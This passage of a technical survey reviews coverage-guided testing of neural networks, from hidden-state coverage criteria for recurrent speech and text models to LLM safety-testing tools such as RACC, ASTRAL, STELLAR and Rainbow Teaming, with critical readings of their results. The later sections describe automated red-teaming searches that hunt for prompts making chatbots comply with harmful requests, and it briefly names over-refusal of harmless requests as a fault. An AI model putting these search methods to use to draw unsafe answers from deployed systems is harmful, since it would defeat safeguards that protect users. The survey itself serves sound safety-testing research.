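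Du and colleagues measured this on DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an earlier version. They altered recordings slightly and checked whether those that shared fewer boxes with the original also had transcripts that differed more from the original's. With six directions and ten intervals, the correlation was −0.54, so the map reflected the changes in output moderately well. With 40 intervals, the correlation was only −0.06.

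They ran into the same limit when they used traces to detect adversarial recordings. For each recording, the program converted the model's transcript back to speech and compared the traces of the two recordings. At the best setting, it ranked an adversarial and an ordinary recording correctly 89% of the time. With three directions and 80 intervals, it did no better than chance.

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) group similar hidden states by clustering, so the distribution of the states determines the regions. They argue that fixed boxes and discarded directions can lose patterns in the data. Their speech test was much easier than transcription because the model only had to recognise eight spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left".

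### What DeepCruiser and DeepStellar found

DeepCruiser makes new recordings with eight transformations. It can add white noise, shift the pitch, trim silence, change the speed, change the volume, even out loud and quiet passages, or filter out high or low frequencies. One small change seldom makes speech unintelligible, but several together can, so the program sorts the stronger transformations into three groups, which affect volume, speed and clarity, and applies at most one transformation from each group to any recording. Trimming silence and evening out the volume don't count towards this limit.

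The search follows the usual loop and counts a failure when the word error rate exceeds a set threshold. Twelve hours of searching from 100 initial recordings raised state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest map and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest.

The average word error rate of the generated recordings was higher on the finer maps, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that covering more states exposes more errors. But a finer map also lets more recordings into the queue, so later ones may have gone through more transformations, which alone could raise the error rate. All of DeepCruiser's searches used coverage guidance, so its experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

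DeepStellar tested whether coverage responds specifically to failures. It started with 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed perfectly, then added either 1,100 slightly altered copies or 1,100 adversarial recordings, which another team's attack had tuned to make the model output a chosen command.

| Map | Measure | Originals | With altered copies | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
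| 3 directions, 10 intervals | State coverage | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | Transition coverage | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | State coverage | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | Transition coverage | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

State coverage on the coarser map rose about as much for simple noise and volume changes as for adversarial recordings that made the model write something entirely different, so a search guided by it would not have favored the serious failures. The transition counts, and state coverage on the finer map, rose more for the adversarial recordings.

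Du and colleagues compared a search guided by state coverage with a random search, but only on two recurrent networks that read images of digits. In six hours, the guided search found 87,596 distinct failures on one network and 69,777 on the other, while the random search found 2,219 and 19,738. The guided search therefore found about 39 times as many failures on the first network and 3.5 times as many on the second, although the networks were equally accurate.

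The paper describes the random search only as testing without coverage guidance. If the random search always went back to the original images while the guided search kept editing its own results, part of the guided search's advantage came from accumulating changes. The search guided by transition coverage reached higher transition coverage than the state-guided search on both networks but found only about half as many failures, so higher transition coverage did not lead to more failures here.

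### Following change over time

A transition links only two neighbouring steps. testRNN, a tool by Huang, Sun and their co-workers, can track longer stretches. Its temporal coverage splits the hidden state's values over a passage into five segments, averages each segment and labels it with one of three letters according to its level. The letters form a pattern such as "acbab", and coverage is the share of the 243 (3⁵) possible patterns that the tests produce.

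Two simpler criteria apply to individual steps. Step-wise coverage detects sharp changes in the hidden state. In a film review, "horrible" or "fun" causes such a change, but "movie" does not. Boundary coverage detects values near the extremes seen in training.

On film reviews, a search that targeted uncovered conditions found 367 failures in 10,000 tests, from 97 different reviews. Random mutation found 308 failures from 88 reviews, so the gain was modest. Huang and colleagues assume that all their edits preserve the meaning, but some edits delete random words, so some of the failures may be false alarms.

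### RNN-Test's two coverage measures

Guo and colleagues wanted coverage criteria that need no training data. They mainly tested LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that has two sets of numbers at each step, the cell state and the hidden state. The cell state is the network's longer-term memory, and gates control how much of it is kept. The hidden state is what the network computes from that memory and passes on. Their method, RNN-Test, has a coverage measure for each state.

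hidden-state coverage = |{e : e = max(h), h ∈ H}| / |H|

H contains all the hidden-state numbers, with one list h for each time step, layer and input. A number e is covered if it is the largest in its list. For example, in the list (0.2, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4), only the second number is covered. The largest number often has the most influence on which word the model predicts next, so the aim is for every position to hold the largest number at least once.

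Taken literally, the formula gives the same coverage for every test set, because each list has exactly one largest number (barring ties). With 200 numbers per list, coverage would always be 1/200. Guo and colleagues report varying values, so their program presumably counts a position as covered once any input has put the largest number there. Full coverage would then take at least 200 inputs, so saturation would be much less likely.

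cell-state coverage of section i = |{e ∈ C : tanh(e) ∈ section i}| / |C|

C contains all the cell-state values. The tanh function maps each one to the range from −1 to 1, which the program divides into five sections. Most values fall in the middle, so the outer sections are harder for tests to reach. Hidden-state coverage works on any recurrent network, but cell-state coverage works only on LSTMs and similar designs that have a cell state.

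### Searching for damage and coverage together

RNN-Test changes an input so as to increase the sum of two quantities:

objective = Σ (hₜ₋₁ + cₜ − hₜ) + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ)

The first sum runs over the layers at one randomly chosen time step t, where hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, cₜ the current cell state and hₜ the current hidden state. A rise in hₜ₋₁ or cₜ usually raises hₜ. The search is designed to raise hₜ₋₁ and cₜ while lowering hₜ, because this unusual combination is expected to disrupt the model's later calculations.

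This part of the objective doesn't measure the model's error, and the search doesn't use the correct answer. Guo and colleagues measure the drop in performance after the search, using perplexity for the language model and word errors and BLEU for the other two models.

The second sum, the coverage part, contains m states that no test has covered yet. The program mostly chooses states that are nearly covered. For hidden-state coverage, these are numbers close to the largest in their list, and for cell-state coverage, they are numbers just short of one of the outer sections. A small change in value may be enough to cover them, so coverage rises sooner than with random targets.

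The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the input raises the objective fastest. For a recording, it simply adds a small step in that direction to the sound. For text, it works on the embedding of a word:

1. It adds the gradient to the embedding, which gives a list of numbers that normally belongs to no real word.
2. It finds the word in the vocabulary whose embedding is nearest.
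3. If that is still the original word, it multiplies the gradient by 2, then 3 and so on, up to a limit, and looks again.
4. It stops at the first different word and puts this into the sentence.

In one example, "no it was n't black monday" became "no it was n't black $", and the perplexity rose from 260 to 514. The word with the nearest embedding is supposed to be related to the original, but "$" is a poor substitute for "Monday". RNN-Test has no further check on meaning or grammar.

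### Results on text and speech

Guo and colleagues tested the Penn Treebank language model with 25 sentences, a spelling-correction model with 160 misspelled sentences, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with 20 recordings. They ran each search three times, changing one word or character per text.

They compared RNN-Test with random edits (random noise for speech) and with two methods they adapted from images, FGSM and DLFuzz. FGSM changes the input along the gradient of the model's error, and DLFuzz changes it both to cause wrong outputs and to increase neuron coverage. They also ran the coverage part of RNN-Test on its own. In the table, "worse" is the share of changed inputs on which the model did worse than on the original, which the paper calls the success rate.

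| Search | Language model: perplexity | Spelling model: errors | Spelling model: worse | DeepSpeech: errors | DeepSpeech: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 150.46 | 5.63 | – | 5.50 | – |
| Random edits or noise | 229.97 | 7.10 | 65% | 5.35 | 41% |
| FGSM | 240.07 | 7.19 | 74% | 6.65 | 90% |
| DLFuzz | 233.35 | 7.07 | 74% | 6.18 | 68% |
| RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage | 285.13 | 7.40 | 74% | 8.10 | 100% |
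| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 277.44 | 7.49 | 76% | 7.80 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 150.46 | 7.03 | 74% | 5.45 | 10% |
| Hidden-state coverage alone | 238.07 | 7.48 | 75% | 5.65 | 40% |
| Cell-state coverage alone | 236.96 | 8.00 | 78% | 5.35 | 55% |

The error figures, which the paper calls word error rates, are probably the average number of errors per recording. They can't be on the usual scale, where 5.50 would mean five and a half errors for every word spoken, because the paper gives DeepSpeech's normal word error rate as 16%. Nearly all the DeepSpeech figures are also multiples of 0.05, as averages of whole numbers over 20 recordings would be. If this interpretation is right, the full search raised the total from 110 errors to 162.

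The paper's summary also mixes relative and absolute increases. RNN-Test's "17.29% higher" error on DeepSpeech compared with FGSM is a relative increase, from 6.65 to 7.80, while the "10% higher" success rate in the same sentence is an increase of 10 percentage points, from 90% to 100%.

RNN-Test did best on DeepSpeech. Every altered recording had a worse transcript than its original, although the changes to the sound were very small. One transcript went from "the shop as closed on mondays", which was already slightly wrong, to "the shop as close tan monas". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such changes often stop working when the recording is played through a loudspeaker. The changes therefore don't show how the model would fail in a real room.

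The language-model result is weaker. Random edits alone raised perplexity by about 80 points, 59% of the rise from the full search. A higher perplexity may not be a fault, since the model should assign "black $" a lower probability than "black monday". On the spelling model, all the searches performed similarly, and Guo and colleagues suggest that it has too few characters to choose from for a gradient to help much.

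They also compared RNN-Test with testRNN on a classifier of digit images. RNN-Test made the classifier fail on 69.6% or 55.8% of its test images, depending on the coverage measure, compared with at most 3.15% for testRNN. But they took testRNN's figures from its paper, which used a different network. RNN-Test also had the advantage of using gradients, while testRNN mutated images and observed the results.

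### How much the coverage contributed

Coverage guidance alone barely changed DeepSpeech's average error, which was 5.65 with hidden-state coverage and 5.35 with cell-state coverage, compared with 5.50 on the original recordings. Even so, 40% and 55% of the altered recordings, respectively, counted as successes, because a success is any recording whose transcript got worse. Other recordings must have improved by about as much, which kept the average nearly the same. Random noise gave a similar result, with an error of 5.35 and a success rate of 41%.

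Cell-state coverage alone produced the highest error on the spelling model, 8.00. Adding the other half of the objective lowered this to 7.49, so combining the two halves doesn't always produce more error than using one alone.

Guo and colleagues don't report how much damage the first half of RNN-Test's objective does without coverage. Their closest test of what coverage contributes is a comparison of FGSM with and without it. On the language model, adding either coverage measure raised the perplexity from 240 to 257. On DeepSpeech, the average error rose from 6.65 to 6.75 or 6.80, depending on the measure, which is two or three more errors across the 20 recordings. The success rate stayed at 90%. On the spelling model, hidden-state coverage raised the error slightly and cell-state coverage lowered it slightly. With so few inputs, most of these differences could be due to chance.

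The researchers also checked whether higher coverage correlated with more damage on the three models. They found weak positive or negative correlations, but did not report the figures. Coverage varied by no more than about 5% between the search methods, even when the damage varied a lot. They conclude that testers should give more weight to the model's performance than to the coverage value. In favour of coverage guidance, they show that it changes inputs in different directions from the other methods. It might therefore find different failures, but they did not count the kinds of failure to test this.

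### Retraining the language model

Guo and colleagues then added 82.5 kilobytes of adversarial text to the language model's 5.1 megabytes of training data and retrained it. Perplexity on the test set fell from 117.53 to 102.75, an improvement of 12.6%. On the separate validation set, which developers use to monitor training, it fell only from 122.44 to 121.02, or 1.2%.

The validation and test sets are ordinary text from the same source, so they should improve by similar amounts. The test set may have improved more because the 25 sentences that RNN-Test mutated came from it. If the text added to the training data also came from there, the model trained on near-copies of sentences it was later tested on. The paper doesn't give the origin of the added text, so the small improvement on the validation set is the safer estimate.

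### Speech recognisers since then

Few current speech recognisers are built like DeepSpeech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking that listed 86 models in March 2026, describes the designs of its open-source entries. Their encoders, which turn sound into lists of numbers, are usually Conformers (transformers with added convolutions, which pick up local patterns), encoders like Whisper's, or models such as wav2vec 2.0 that were first trained on unlabelled speech. Their decoders, which produce the text, may be transformers, full language models or something much simpler.

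*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages and has two versions, which add either a single layer or a transformer decoder to a wav2vec 2.0 encoder. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes the popular practice of connecting an encoder to a large language model, but IBM's model, a Conformer with 470 million parameters, omits the language model to save memory and time.

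Some speech recognisers still use recurrence in a small part of the model. A transducer, one of the decoder types on the leaderboard, can use an LSTM to track the text written so far. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) examines such a model from NVIDIA. A 17-layer Conformer processes the sound, and the paper identifies an LSTM only in the output stage. Cell-state coverage would apply only to that stage.

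Transformers also have hidden states that can be mapped, and *LUNA* (2023) extends this kind of analysis from recurrent networks to large language models.

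## Measuring the meanings and input features a test set covers

Criteria that count neurons or map hidden states give high scores to almost any unfamiliar input, including scrambled film reviews. Testers often want to know something more specific, such as whether their tests include questions about hospitals as well as restaurants, or slang as well as polite requests. Newer criteria count these kinds of content directly. Some detect them from the model's hidden states. Others use only the input and output text, so they also work on commercial models whose neurons outsiders can't inspect.

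### Concepts as directions in the hidden state

*RACC* (representation-aware coverage criteria; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces criteria of the first kind for safety testing. A safety test sends a chatbot a harmful request, such as a request for help with fraud, and the chatbot fails if it complies. RACC estimates how many kinds of harmful request a test set contains.

The tester first chooses a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of interest. A program runs them through the target model and records the hidden states in four middle layers, 15 to 18 of 32. Principal component analysis, which DeepCruiser also used, then finds the 64 directions along which the states in a layer differ most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a concept. The activation of concept j for a prompt x is:

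f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, and v_j is direction j. The activation measures how far the prompt lies from the average in that direction. Two of the six criteria count single concepts and pairs of concepts that pass a threshold ε. For a test set T and n concepts:

feature coverage = |{j : f_j(x) > ε for some x in T}| / n

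pairwise coverage = |{(i, j) : i < j, f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε for some x in T}| / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose there are four concepts, and two prompts have activations of (6, 3, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 7, 3). The paper's threshold for single concepts is 5, so the first prompt covers concept 1, the second covers concept 3, and feature coverage is 2/4. The threshold for pairs is 2.5. The first prompt covers one pair (1 and 2) and the second covers three (2 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 4), so pairwise coverage is 4/6. With 64 concepts, there are 2,016 pairs.

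Two more criteria apply top-k coverage (with k = 2) and k-multisection coverage (with ten sections) to concepts instead of neurons. The last two criteria are based on 32 clusters of calibration prompts. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters that are the nearest cluster to at least one test prompt. Boundary coverage counts a cluster only if at least one of those prompts is also more than a set distance from the cluster's centre.

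Principal component analysis finds directions of variation, which may not each correspond to an idea a person would recognise. Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts that lay furthest along five of the top ten directions in one model and labelled them with themes such as deception, harassment and violence. The themes look coherent, but five directions are weak evidence about the other 59. The paper also describes activation as a magnitude, but its formulas count only prompts on the positive side of each direction, and which side is positive is arbitrary.

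### Adding harmless prompts and paraphrases

The main experiment used the chat models Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from SorryBench, which has more than 400 in 44 categories, and from the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands in ten categories. Wei and colleagues enlarged a plain set of requests in four ways, each time to the same size. They then compared the average change in RACC's six criteria with the average change in five neuron-level criteria.

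| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases of harmful requests | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Requests that made the model fail | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

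Harmless instructions raised the neuron-level average far more than anything else but barely changed RACC's. When harmless instructions replaced some of the original requests, the neuron-level average still rose, by 16.76% and 30.35%, while RACC's average fell by 4.90% and 9.57%. A search guided by these neuron criteria could therefore fill its queue with prompts that don't test safety.

The neuron criteria are working correctly, because ordinary instructions do activate neurons that harmful requests don't. A tester checking general behaviour might want to include such instructions. Refusing a harmless request is also a fault in safety testing (the "OR" in ORBench stands for over-refusal), but RACC gives almost no credit for tests of that fault.

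There is weaker evidence that RACC rises more for requests that cause failures than for other harmful requests. It did so on average, but so did the neuron criteria. On Vicuna with SorryBench, the two kinds of request raised RACC by almost the same amount, 7.63% and 7.62%. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings of RACC's three single-concept criteria on Vicuna, the other harmful requests usually raised coverage more, although the paper's text states the opposite. At the standard threshold on SorryBench, for example, they raised feature coverage by 3.24%, and the requests that caused failures didn't raise it at all.

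Some of these differences may be noise, because three tables report different increases from requests that caused failures (7.63%, 10.20% and 7.94%) for the same model, benchmark and default settings. A gap of two percentage points between two kinds of prompt therefore means little, but the gap between 0.76% and 21.56% is much too large to dismiss as noise.

RACC can also saturate. The plain requests alone gave Qwen a feature coverage of 0.99 on SorryBench and 1.00 on ORBench, and a pairwise coverage of 1.00 on both. Qwen's activations evidently pass the thresholds more easily than the other two models' do. Wei and colleagues used the same thresholds for all three models, but they also offer a version that sets them from each model's calibration data.

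### Ranking prompts from a mixed pool

In the first of two practical trials, half of each pool of candidate prompts was useful, and the other half consisted of paraphrases and harmless instructions. A program grouped the candidates into batches and ranked the batches by how much coverage each would add to a fixed base set. When it had selected half the batches, the average share of useful prompts among those selected was 0.70 on SorryBench and 0.67 on ORBench with RACC, compared with 0.25 and 0.38 with the neuron criteria. Random selection would have given about 0.5, so the neuron criteria did worse than random selection.

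The second trial used pools in which 70% of the prompts had failed to get a harmful answer. After half the batches, the different averages of RACC's criteria had selected 110 to 115 successful prompts from about 37 or 38 categories, compared with 89 from 33 categories for the neuron-level average. The advantage varied by model and was small on Llama 2, where the average of RACC's cluster and pair criteria selected 74 successful prompts and the neuron criteria selected 72.

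Neither trial included a simple text-based baseline. A program that discarded near-duplicates and used a small classifier to check whether each prompt was harmful might have filtered the first pool just as well, without access to hidden states.

### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC can only measure variety along directions that its calibration set contains. Wei and colleagues examined this by dividing ORBench's ten categories into five pairs and calibrating on one pair at a time. They then measured test sets of 100 prompts, each from two categories. Compared with test sets whose categories both matched the calibration pair, RACC's average was 10% lower when one category matched and 25% lower when neither did. The three criteria based on pairs and clusters fell by 34% when neither matched.

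The researchers count this as a success because it shows that RACC responds to the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means that if the calibration set omits a kind of harm, RACC will undervalue requests of that kind, and a guided search will tend to skip them. If the developers overlooked the same harm when they trained the model, those are the requests a tester most needs. A tester can't detect the omission from a high score. One way to check for it would be to leave a known category out of the calibration set and measure how far the score of its prompts drops.

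With the full calibration set, test sets of 100 prompts from ten known categories scored 52% higher on RACC than sets from two, while the average neuron-level score was 1% higher.

The calibration set does not have to be large. On Vicuna, ten prompts were too few, because adding paraphrases raised RACC slightly more than adding requests that caused failures. With 20 prompts, the requests that caused failures mostly raised it more. With 100, they raised it by 10.20%, compared with 2.79% for paraphrases.

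Harmless prompts can also score highly. Wei and colleagues looked for the prompt in ORBench's toxic collection that added most to each criterion. For pairwise coverage, it was a question about how the chatbot protects user data from hackers, which activated 24 concepts and so covered 276 pairs. The question is harmless but shares vocabulary with harmful requests. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the criteria behave on today's leading models.

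### Dividing up the inputs instead

Testers of conventional programs have long used a specification, which defines what the program should accept, to divide possible inputs into groups. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that neural networks have no such document. Some coverage criteria instead use a second network that compresses each training input into a short list of numbers. They divide the range of each number into sections and count the combinations of sections that the tests reach. This needs no access to the target model, but the sections have no names, so testers can't tell from a gap in coverage what input to write next.

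When an application has written requirements, a tester can count how many of them the tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) starts from a prompt that lists what a program should do. It measures how surprising a test is to a language model given the whole list, then measures again with extra emphasis on one requirement. If the emphasis makes the test less surprising by at least a set amount, the test covers that requirement. The method can show that no test covers a listed requirement, such as a refund rule, but it can't identify requirements missing from the prompt.

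Another option is to choose features by hand. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, did this for safety tests with 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (including slang, misspellings and questions) and five kinds of persuasion. Every combination is one cell of a grid:

14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells

A language model writes a set number of prompts for each cell, the target model answers them, and a judge model labels each answer safe or unsafe. This covers every cell by design, so the grid mainly keeps the test set balanced. Ugarte and colleagues cite a safety dataset in which only one of 839 entries about drugs mentioned fentanyl. A tester can save time by requiring only that each pair of feature values appear together in at least one test, which is possible with 84 combinations instead of 420.

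Ugarte and colleagues report that ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe answers as existing fixed datasets did with the same number of tests. The grid may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt writer also had access to recent news and to examples that had already made GPT-3.5 fail. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes using ASTRAL to test a commercial model before its release.

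ASTRAL doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests, so it runs as many tests on a cell where the model never fails as on one where it usually does. Large grids are also impractical. Eight features with five values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 22 days to test at five seconds each.

### STELLAR's search through the combinations

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier tests to decide which combinations to try next. Most of the team works at BMW, and one of the systems they tested was the company's own in-car navigation assistant.

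They describe each test by content features (such as venue type and rating), style features (such as politeness and slang) and perturbations (such as missing words, or words replaced by similar-sounding ones). A test might combine "bar", "Italian", "rating: 4", "polite" and "no perturbation". A language model turns this into a request such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Rules exclude senseless combinations, such as a car repair shop with a preferred cuisine.

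The search keeps 20 combinations at a time. It picks those with the worst scores for the target model, swaps feature values between them, changes a few values at random and tests the new requests. It changes the description rather than the sentence, so it can turn a polite request into slang without working out which words to edit. It discards requests that are nearly identical to earlier ones.

For safety tests, a judge model scores each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the search looks for low scores. The navigation tests have two scores. The first rates the wording of the reply:

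response score = 0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

Sorokin and colleagues derived the weights from the ratings of ten BMW employees. The second score measures how well the suggested venue fits the request, and the test fails if either score is below 0.75. If relevance is graded 0, 0.5 or 1, a reply that is only partly relevant but otherwise perfect scores 0.725 and fails. An otherwise perfect reply that offers no next step scores 0.85 and passes.

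The safety tests covered six language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-Chat. Each safety search ran for two hours, and each navigation search ran for three. The researchers compared STELLAR with random combinations, four-way testing (which covers every combination of four feature values) and, for safety only, ASTRAL. STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as these methods and 2.5 times as many on average.

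ASTRAL found more failures than both random and four-way testing on only two of the six models. Its grid therefore seems to have added little beyond balance, although Sorokin and colleagues ran it without web access, which may have weakened it. STELLAR does not measure coverage during the search, so its advantage came from the scores.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on the wording of navigation replies, where 1 means no false positives or false negatives. Some of the extra failures STELLAR found may therefore be the judge's mistakes.

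A BMW testing expert also reviewed nine types of failure in the company's navigation assistant, two of which were new to the expert. In one, a perturbed request made the system misread part of a place name. In the other, the assistant told the user to apply an internal search filter. STELLAR found 83% of the examples of the first type and 60% of the second, but it found more failures overall, so it could be expected to find most examples of any type.

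### Rewarding distance from known failures

A search that favours low scores tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. In the safety tests, random search reached more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six models, even though it found fewer failures.

Their follow-up, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, adds a store of earlier failures. For a store A and a new request x:

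distance(A, x) = min over t in A of d(t, x)

The function d compares the embeddings of two requests, so the formula gives the distance to the most similar stored failure. TensorFuzz applied the same idea to activations. The new search, STELLAR-D, looks for tests with both low scores and large distances, and stores a failure only if its distance is more than 0.2. It also regularly replaces the least promising tests with random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several random candidates for each replacement and uses the one furthest from the stored failures.

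The researchers tested 18 combinations of five systems and different language models, running more than a million tests in all. Each search lasted two hours. To compare the spread of failures fairly, they counted clusters in equal-sized samples of each method's failures. The table gives averages over the models for four of the systems. "Coverage" is the share of clusters reached.

| System | Failures: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random | Coverage: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random |
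|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

STELLAR-DS found between a quarter and almost half fewer failures than STELLAR, but they were somewhat more varied. On the fifth system, BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, it did no better than random search, finding 147 failures against 144, with the same coverage of 96%. Four-way testing found slightly more failures than STELLAR-DS on the open-source car controls (57 against 50), but they were much less varied, with a coverage of 28%.

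The text reports no statistically significant difference on safety between STELLAR and the two new versions, which is hard to reconcile with the failure counts. On GPT-4o, STELLAR averaged 216 failures over six runs, against 96 for STELLAR-D and 114 for STELLAR-DS, and each method's count varied by less than 20 between runs.

Equal-sized samples show how varied a typical handful of failures is, which matters if people will read only a few. They don't show the total number of clusters in the whole list, which would matter to a developer who can process all of it. STELLAR's longer lists might contain more clusters, but the researchers don't report the totals for these runs.

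### Keeping the best input in each cell

A grid can also guide the search while it runs. Quality-diversity algorithms keep an archive with a cell for each combination of features, and the best-known of them, MAP-Elites, stores a single input per cell. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to create training problems for language models, describes the procedure. The program takes an input from the archive, mutates it, finds the cell the result belongs to and scores it. It stores the new input if the cell is empty or holds an input with a lower score, which the new one replaces.

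Suppose a tester of a navigation assistant chooses two features, topic and style, with two values each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the assistant did worse. (The example is made up.)

1. The archive starts with "Could you please find me an Italian restaurant?", which scores 0.2 and occupies the restaurant/polite cell.
2. A mutation changes the style to "Any decent Italian grub round here?" This scores 0.5 and fills the empty restaurant/slang cell.
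3. A mutation of that request asks "Where's the nearest hospital, mate?" It scores only 0.1, but the hospital/slang cell is empty, so the program keeps it.
4. Another slang request for a restaurant scores 0.4. The cell already holds one that scores 0.5, so the program discards the new one.
5. A third, "Wanna grab pizza, where's good?", scores 0.7 and replaces the 0.5.

| | Polite | Slang |
|---|---|---|
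| Restaurant | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hospital | empty | 0.1 |

Coverage is now 3/4. The program threw away a request that scored 0.4 and kept one that scored 0.1, because it compares inputs only within the same cell. A search that kept the three highest scores overall would have selected three slang requests for restaurants. The hospital request may also be useful later, since making it polite would fill the last cell.

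*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) brought this method to the testing of language models. It applied the method mainly to safety, with risk category and prompt style as features, and also to question answering. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a later account of the work, reports that a judge model compares the new prompt with the one in the cell and decides which is better, without using numerical scores. It also describes a filter that rejects mutations too similar to the prompt they came from.

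An archive of this kind depends on its features, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to choose them in advance and that the size of the grid limits how many prompts a search can produce. If the navigation assistant fails whenever a request contains a number, a grid of topics and styles has no cell for that failure, and the search may find it only by luck. A full archive may also contain few failures, because a cell counts as filled even when the model handled the prompt in it perfectly.

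*RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, keeps several prompts in each cell and scores each one numerically. Two different faults in the same cell can then both be kept, whereas the original method would have discarded one. *RainbowPlus* also argues that comparing prompts in pairs is slow and makes poor use of the scores. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. The tester doesn't have to choose features, but the groups no longer have names that show what is missing.

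### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder might supply features that have names but that nobody had to choose in advance. It is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state x as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zWᵀ

W is a table of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises differences between the state x and its reconstruction x̂. The second penalises having many nonzero or large values in z, so each position in z, called a feature, tends to respond to something specific. A person or a language model can then describe a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

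Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, turned this into a coverage measure. They used it to create training data and not to generate tests. They first collect the features that a large reference dataset activates and ask GPT-4o mini which ones are relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, it accepted a feature that responds to questions about cheating in exams and rejected one that responds to the word "According". Coverage is then:

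feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the new data / relevant features active in the reference data

The features active only in the reference data are the gaps to fill. For each gap, a language model writes new examples from the feature's description, and the program keeps those that activate the feature strongly enough.

On toxicity detection, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the accuracy of the models trained on the data. Accuracy still rose as new examples covered more of the missing features when Li and colleagues held the number of those examples at 200, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the correlation. On instruction following, 2,000 examples made this way worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method.

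A tester could use the same list of gaps to decide which tests to write, and its descriptions would be far easier to act on than an inactive neuron. Such tests wouldn't necessarily find more failures, though. A model learns from examples of what it lacks, but it may already handle an untested topic well. The list also can't include a feature that the reference dataset never activates, a weakness shared by RACC's calibration set.

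Testers without access to a model's hidden states might be able to use features from another model instead. Li and colleagues found that features from Llama 3.1 were more useful for training Qwen 2 than Qwen 2's own, with gains of 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. However, the features came from a single layer, and they suspect this is too little for complicated reasoning, which depends on several layers together.

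## Deciding which inputs to keep and mutate next

Candidates often rank differently by score than by coverage gain. One input may badly damage the target model's output without activating any new neurons, while another activates many but leaves the output correct. The retention rule determines which of them the search keeps and mutates.

### The common queue algorithm

Most coverage-guided searches use some version of this procedure, which is LeCov's plus a validity check:

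```
queue    = initial seeds
failures = empty list
covered  = units that the initial seeds reach

while the budget lasts and the queue is not empty:
    take a seed from the queue
    candidate = mutate(seed)
    if the candidate is invalid:
        discard it and start the next round
    run the target model on the candidate
    if the output is a failure:
        add the candidate to failures
    else if the candidate reaches units outside covered:
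        add the candidate to the queue
        add its new units to covered
    else:
        discard the candidate
```

Coverage matters here only for inputs that the model handles correctly. A failing input goes straight into the report, and the search never mutates it. This saves developers from reading dozens of near-copies of the same failure, but it also limits how severe a failure the search can find. Suppose the oracle counts any wrong word in a transcript as a failure, and a recording says "do not turn off the kitchen light". If a little traffic noise makes the recogniser write "lights" for "light", the search stops mutating that recording. It never adds the extra noise that might have made the recogniser drop the "not".

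In TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow check for failure and for new coverage separately, so a failing input with new coverage is both recorded as a failure and kept for mutation. ASDF, the speech tester, mutates the sentences that caused failures, and STELLAR generates new requests from those with the worst scores. Rules like these need a way to filter out duplicates. Sorokin and colleagues discard any request whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of another.

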